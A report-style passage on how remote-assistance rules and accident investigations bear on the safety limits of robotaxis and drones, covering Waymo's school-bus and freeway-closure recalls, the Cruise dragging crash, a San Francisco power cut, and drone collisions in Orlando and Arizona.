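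A company could track separation by counting how often its cars came closer to another road user than their software allows. Researchers report this figure for simulated robots, and robotaxis record the positions and speeds needed to calculate it. None of the seven companies gave Markey such a count.

California has begun to collect some evidence on whether driverless cars obey traffic rules. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars appears to break one. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out two weaknesses. The company itself has to forward the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and police need not send a copy. The rules also set no penalty.

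### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and is working on legislation.

California adopted detailed rules in April 2026. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives information, advice or a revised goal, from a remote driver, who performs at least part of the driving in real time. For driverless testing and deployment, a company must tell the DMV its average and maximum delays and describe the tests showing that its operations can cope with them. These rules require more disclosure than most companies gave Markey.

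Remote assistants and drivers need training and a valid driver's licence. The DMV has confirmed to the Assembly that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo's arrangement in the Philippines meets the licence requirement. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period. The Assembly paper lists no similar limit for remote assistants, and Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

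California also abolished its "disengagement" reports, in which companies testing cars listed each time the self-driving mode switched off. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included routine and precautionary cases and offered no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report system failures during testing, as well as vehicles that get stuck in a traffic lane. But they report a stuck vehicle only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The new reports still won't show how often cars need help, because they leave out vehicles that get moving again on an agent's advice.

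According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This is the closest robotaxis come to group control, because one message changes the boundary for a whole fleet. The deadline is for sending the instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave.

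Countries differ on what a remote person may do. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, report that Germany allowed remote support but still prohibited remote driving when they wrote. In their design, a fleet manager watches many vehicles, while a remote operator deals with only one at a time. They cite research arguing that one person cannot do both jobs at once, because understanding a single car's situation takes too much attention. They also want the operator to keep watching when advice takes a car outside its normal operating conditions, for example across a solid line, whereas Waymo's agents normally return to the pool of available agents after answering.

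China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to the commentary on Human Progress, but has since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Such a rule guarantees spare capacity for a surge, but companies must pay many idle staff. California's 30-second deadline lets companies decide how many staff to use, but it covers calls from emergency services, not requests from the cars.

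## Accident and defect investigations: how limits failed

Case investigations reconstruct individual events from video, software records and company filings, so they can find broken limits that crash rates miss. In the United States, the NTSB looks for causes and makes nonbinding recommendations, while NHTSA can demand records and seek a recall. A robotaxi recall is a formal defect report with a software update, so the cars do not have to be brought in for repair.

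### School buses: a change of software

In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its signals on must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's onboard software must apply this rule and can request help from a remote agent.

NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a media report about a car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a bus near children getting off, and turned left around the bus.

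Waymo gave its explanation of the violations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid delaying priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. The software still contained the rule about school buses, but the aim of not delaying priority vehicles could override it.

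Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, had asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* whether the violations were an old problem or a new one. If they were new, Koopman argued, a good record over many miles would not have predicted them, because different software drove those miles. Waymo said the behaviour was new. Adding more miles does not fix this weakness in a per-mile rate, because any update can introduce a fault that the earlier software did not have.

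The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after finishing the update.

By then there was evidence that the update had not been enough. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Claims Journal reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the software fault, the last on 14 November.

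The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had. Waymo declined to suspend service and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district also lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and recorded another two or three violations afterwards.

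### School buses: a wrong answer

In the case of 12 January 2026, the Waymo car was coming towards the bus and correctly stopped for it, before any other vehicle did. Three ordinary cars then passed the bus on the other side of the road, and a fourth passed it in the lane beside the Waymo. The remote agent then answered that the bus had no active signals, and the Waymo drove on, followed by the car behind it. In its preliminary account, the NTSB counts six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo, so five human drivers broke the same law.

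The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the mistake does not support the worry about Waymo's agents in the Philippines. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. Traffic flowing past the bus might have made its signals look inactive, but that is a guess.

One wrong answer released a car that its own software had stopped, despite the companies' assurance that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. Under a stricter design, "yes" would hold the car, and "no" would release it only if the cameras also showed that the bus's lights were off and its stop arms folded. A car might then wait a long time beside an out-of-service bus that the software had misread.

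NHTSA had already recognized that remote assistance might matter. In an information request dated 3 December, it asked Waymo to describe the remote agents' role at stopped buses and the criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. The November update could not have prevented the January violation, because it changed how the software ranks two aims and did not address wrong answers from remote agents.

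NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents it counted happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo completed the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that a query is the start of an inquiry, not a finding. The total number of incidents is not public.

The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was longer and the fleet was growing. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the next 25 school weeks, 60 percent would have come afterwards even though the weekly number had nearly halved. Still, Waymo had described the update as the remedy, and its cars kept passing buses. Koopman counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times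 worse than human drivers at this task, while Waymo maintains that they were better.

### Why collision avoidance cannot replace the bus rule

In its recall report, Waymo played down the danger by noting that a car driving past a bus could still detect and avoid people. A collision eleven days after the January violation suggests that this protection is limited. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a Waymo car passing a queue of stopped vehicles at 17 miles an hour near a school in Santa Monica. A 9-year-old got out of one of the vehicles and ran into the road in front of the Waymo, which braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

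At 17 miles an hour, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 5 metres to stop. If a child steps out from behind a vehicle 3 metres ahead, no filter can prevent the collision. Cars have to stop for school buses because children may step out from behind them. The filter could enforce a lower speed wherever something blocks the view, but at 5 miles an hour the same car would still need about 75 centimetres.

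### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks close lanes to traffic, and the workers in them rely on drivers to stay out. A Waymo car's software has to recognise the closure from signs and cones or have data about it in advance.

Waymo's cars broke this limit 13 times in the spring of 2026, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

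According to the filing, the software in the Bay Area cases may have failed to recognise the roadworks, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second cause would resemble the school-bus fault, since the car would have treated the closure as one consideration among several. A third Waymo recall involved a similar flaw. On faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flood might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

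All the cars had the new software by 29 June. It was meant to recognise roadworks better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside them. Waymo also gave its remote agents more ways to help a car that had entered a closed lane. It had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

In November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. California's DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as saying that the incursions kept recurring despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban stays in place until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

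Waymo said that the Burlingame incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume service (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also took its cars off freeways everywhere else. The California ban was the second halt to its freeway rides in the state in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

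On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for traffic that people direct by hand. Reports disagree on how many vehicles they cover. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) cites the new filing as covering 4,488 vehicles and listing 11 entries into closed lanes. The Machine Record, an online incident register, mentions a report of 3,871, which matches the June filing and was probably carried over from that recall. As of late November, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways instead.

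A separation check would not have stopped these cars, because a car can fit between two cones without touching them. A boundary check could have worked if the closure had been on the stored map. The best opportunity for this was in Phoenix, where the authorities had planned the closures in advance. A closure that starts early or moves during the night is harder to detect this way.

The cases also came in groups. If each car near Burlingame had an independent one-in-100 chance of entering the closure, the chance of three in a row doing so would be one in a million. But cars with the same software and map tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so when one enters a closure, the cars behind it are likely to do the same. Waymo could close the stretch of road to its whole fleet as soon as one car enters it.

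### Police who direct traffic by hand

California's order also cited a Waymo on Highway 280 that tried to pass the Highway Patrol during a traffic break. The officers managed to hold it back. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, for example while someone clears debris. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, recalls being confused on first encountering a traffic break but slowing down anyway.

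The second November recall deals with a related failure, in which cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo has reportedly already sent out an update for this.

Hogan argues that driving is partly social and that no list of rules can cover every improvised arrangement. That seems right in general, although a rule against overtaking a patrol car that is weaving across the road would be easy to write. Recognising when the rule applies is harder. Hogan asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer. A filter that measures distances would let the car obey an impostor as long as the road ahead was clear.

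### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. These requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them. Cars waiting for replies added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

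The timing of the requests mattered more than their number. For example, if one crossing in five led to a request and each answer took a minute, 7,000 crossings would create 1,400 minutes of work. That would keep about four agents busy if the requests were spread over six hours, but 47 if they all came within half an hour, which is two thirds of the number Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

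The cars could block the junction without breaking a safety limit, because a stationary car keeps its distance from everything. The failure resembled deadlock, and a geometric filter could only have kept the cars standing there. The harm falls on others, such as an ambulance that cannot get through.

Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the demand for human agents by removing some of their checks, so the software's judgement must be good enough without them. Only another large power cut would test the change properly. Police often direct traffic by hand at dark junctions, and the November recall suggests that Waymo's cars were not fully prepared for that.

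### A fallback that caused harm

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco made an accident much worse by pulling over, which is normally a safe response to trouble. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the car, which was operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour.

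The fallback worked as designed but relied on incorrect information. A filter that forbids movement towards a person would have held the car still only if the software had kept track of the woman, who was now underneath it. A simpler rule would have kept the car still after any collision that might involve a person until someone had checked, without the software having to locate her. The Waymo car in Santa Monica stopped in its lane after hitting the child, and moved to the kerb only when a remote agent who had called the emergency services gave it directions.

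Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay stationary after such a crash. California had already suspended the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the new software was never in service for long.

### Drones: a wrong file and a missing crane

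In a drone show, each drone follows a path computed in advance, and no operator steers individual aircraft. The audience's safety depends on the whole pattern being in the right place. At a show in Orlando on 21 December 2024, drones collided and fell, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the planned pattern was about seven degrees out of line with the drones' positions on the ground, and the final launch file did not reach every drone. Together, these errors led to collisions and reduced the distance between the show and the audience.

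Rotating the pattern by seven degrees moves a drone that is 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres. If all the drones turn together, the distances between them stay the same, but the pattern may move closer to the crowd. If only some of them receive the new file, drones fly through space that should be clear for others. A filter using the drones' actual positions could have prevented at least some collisions. A geofence would have protected the audience only if its coordinates were right, and a fence loaded from the same faulty file could have moved with the show. An operator could prevent this particular error more simply with a launch program that does not start until every drone has confirmed the same version of the file.

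On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other. Amazon found no fault in the drones, resumed deliveries within days, and added visual inspections for new obstacles such as cranes. These inspections reduce the risk but do not enforce a limit, because a crane can arrive or move after an inspection.

This is the one case in which the missing limit was plainly geometric, and a filter would have prevented both collisions if it had been given the crane's position. Thin structures are hard for sensors to detect, on cars as well as drones. NHTSA handled a Waymo recall in May 2025 over collisions with chains and gates. A rule that stops every flight on a route as soon as one drone is lost there could have saved the second drone without better sensors.

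### Five kinds of cause

Several cases have more than one cause, so the table gives the cause that best explains why the limit or the service failed. The investigations into the school bus cases and the Santa Monica collision are unfinished.

| Case | Main cause | Could a geometric filter have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school bus, January 2026 | A person supplied a wrong fact | No |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Shared software ranked the rule too low | No |
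| Closed freeway lanes | Shared software missed the closure or ranked it too low | Only with the closure on its map |
| Traffic break and hand signals | The rules did not cover the situation | No |
| San Francisco power cut | Too few people for a surge in requests | No, the cars were already standing still |
| Cruise | Software supplied a wrong fact to the fallback | Only if it had kept track of the pedestrian |
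| Orlando drone show | Wrong settings | Yes for some collisions between drones, if it used their actual positions |
| Amazon drones | The crane was missing from the drones' information | Yes, if it had the crane's position |

Orlando is the clearest case in which a geometric filter would have helped with the sensors and maps that the machines already had. With better information, a filter could also have helped with the closed lanes, the Cruise car and the crane. Investigators do not describe a filter that had correct positions and miscalculated in any of these cases. At least for machines in service, it therefore seems more important to improve the information that barrier functions receive than to improve their mathematics. This conclusion is biased, because companies disclose little about their filters and an investigator may not be able to tell whether one was running.

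### Whether the recalls worked

| Recall | Vehicles | Update complete | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | Before any return to driverless service | The business closed |
| Waymo, school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 17 November 2025 | More violations, and a federal query |
| Waymo, freeway roadworks, June 2026 | 3,871 | 29 June 2026 | Three cars entered a closure in November |
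| Waymo, closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No final remedy in late November | Cars kept off freeways |
| Waymo, traffic directed by hand, November 2026 | 4,488 | Reportedly complete | Too early to tell |

The two Waymo updates that have been in use for months did not end the problem, though they may have made it rarer. A software update can remove one cause and leave others, and a limit that depends on recognition can fail for many reasons, such as signs in an unfamiliar place, another aim that takes priority, or a wrong answer from an agent.

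Finding out whether a remedy works also takes time. By the rule of thumb for clean trials, showing that violations have fallen below one every five weeks takes 15 weeks without any. Waymo called its school-bus fixes sufficient on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after completing the update and four days after another violation. Keeping the cars away from the hazard works immediately and needs no such test, but the company loses business. Waymo accepted that loss with the freeway ban but refused to accept it around Austin's schools.

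### How often such failures happen

Case reports include only events that someone noticed. Koopman attributes Austin's large share of the school-bus reports to the cameras on its buses, so Austin's 19 cases and Atlanta's six are not a sound basis for comparing how the cars drove in the two cities.

The violation rate in Austin depends on how many times the cars encountered stopped buses. The 19 violations would be about 1 percent of 2,000 encounters, but about 0.1 percent of 20,000. In December 2025, NHTSA requested the number of encounters for every Waymo car, but its notice opening the recall query does not include those figures.

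The cases also include only failures. If a filter stops a car from following bad advice, there is usually no crash, citation or recall, and the public never hears of it. Eight failures could therefore occur whether filters work almost every time or often fail without consequences.

In its recall report, Cruise estimated the risk of a similar crash with serious injuries at one every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver when the accident happened. On its own, one event in 5 million miles is compatible with any rate from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million, so most of the precision in Cruise's estimate must have come from its assumptions.
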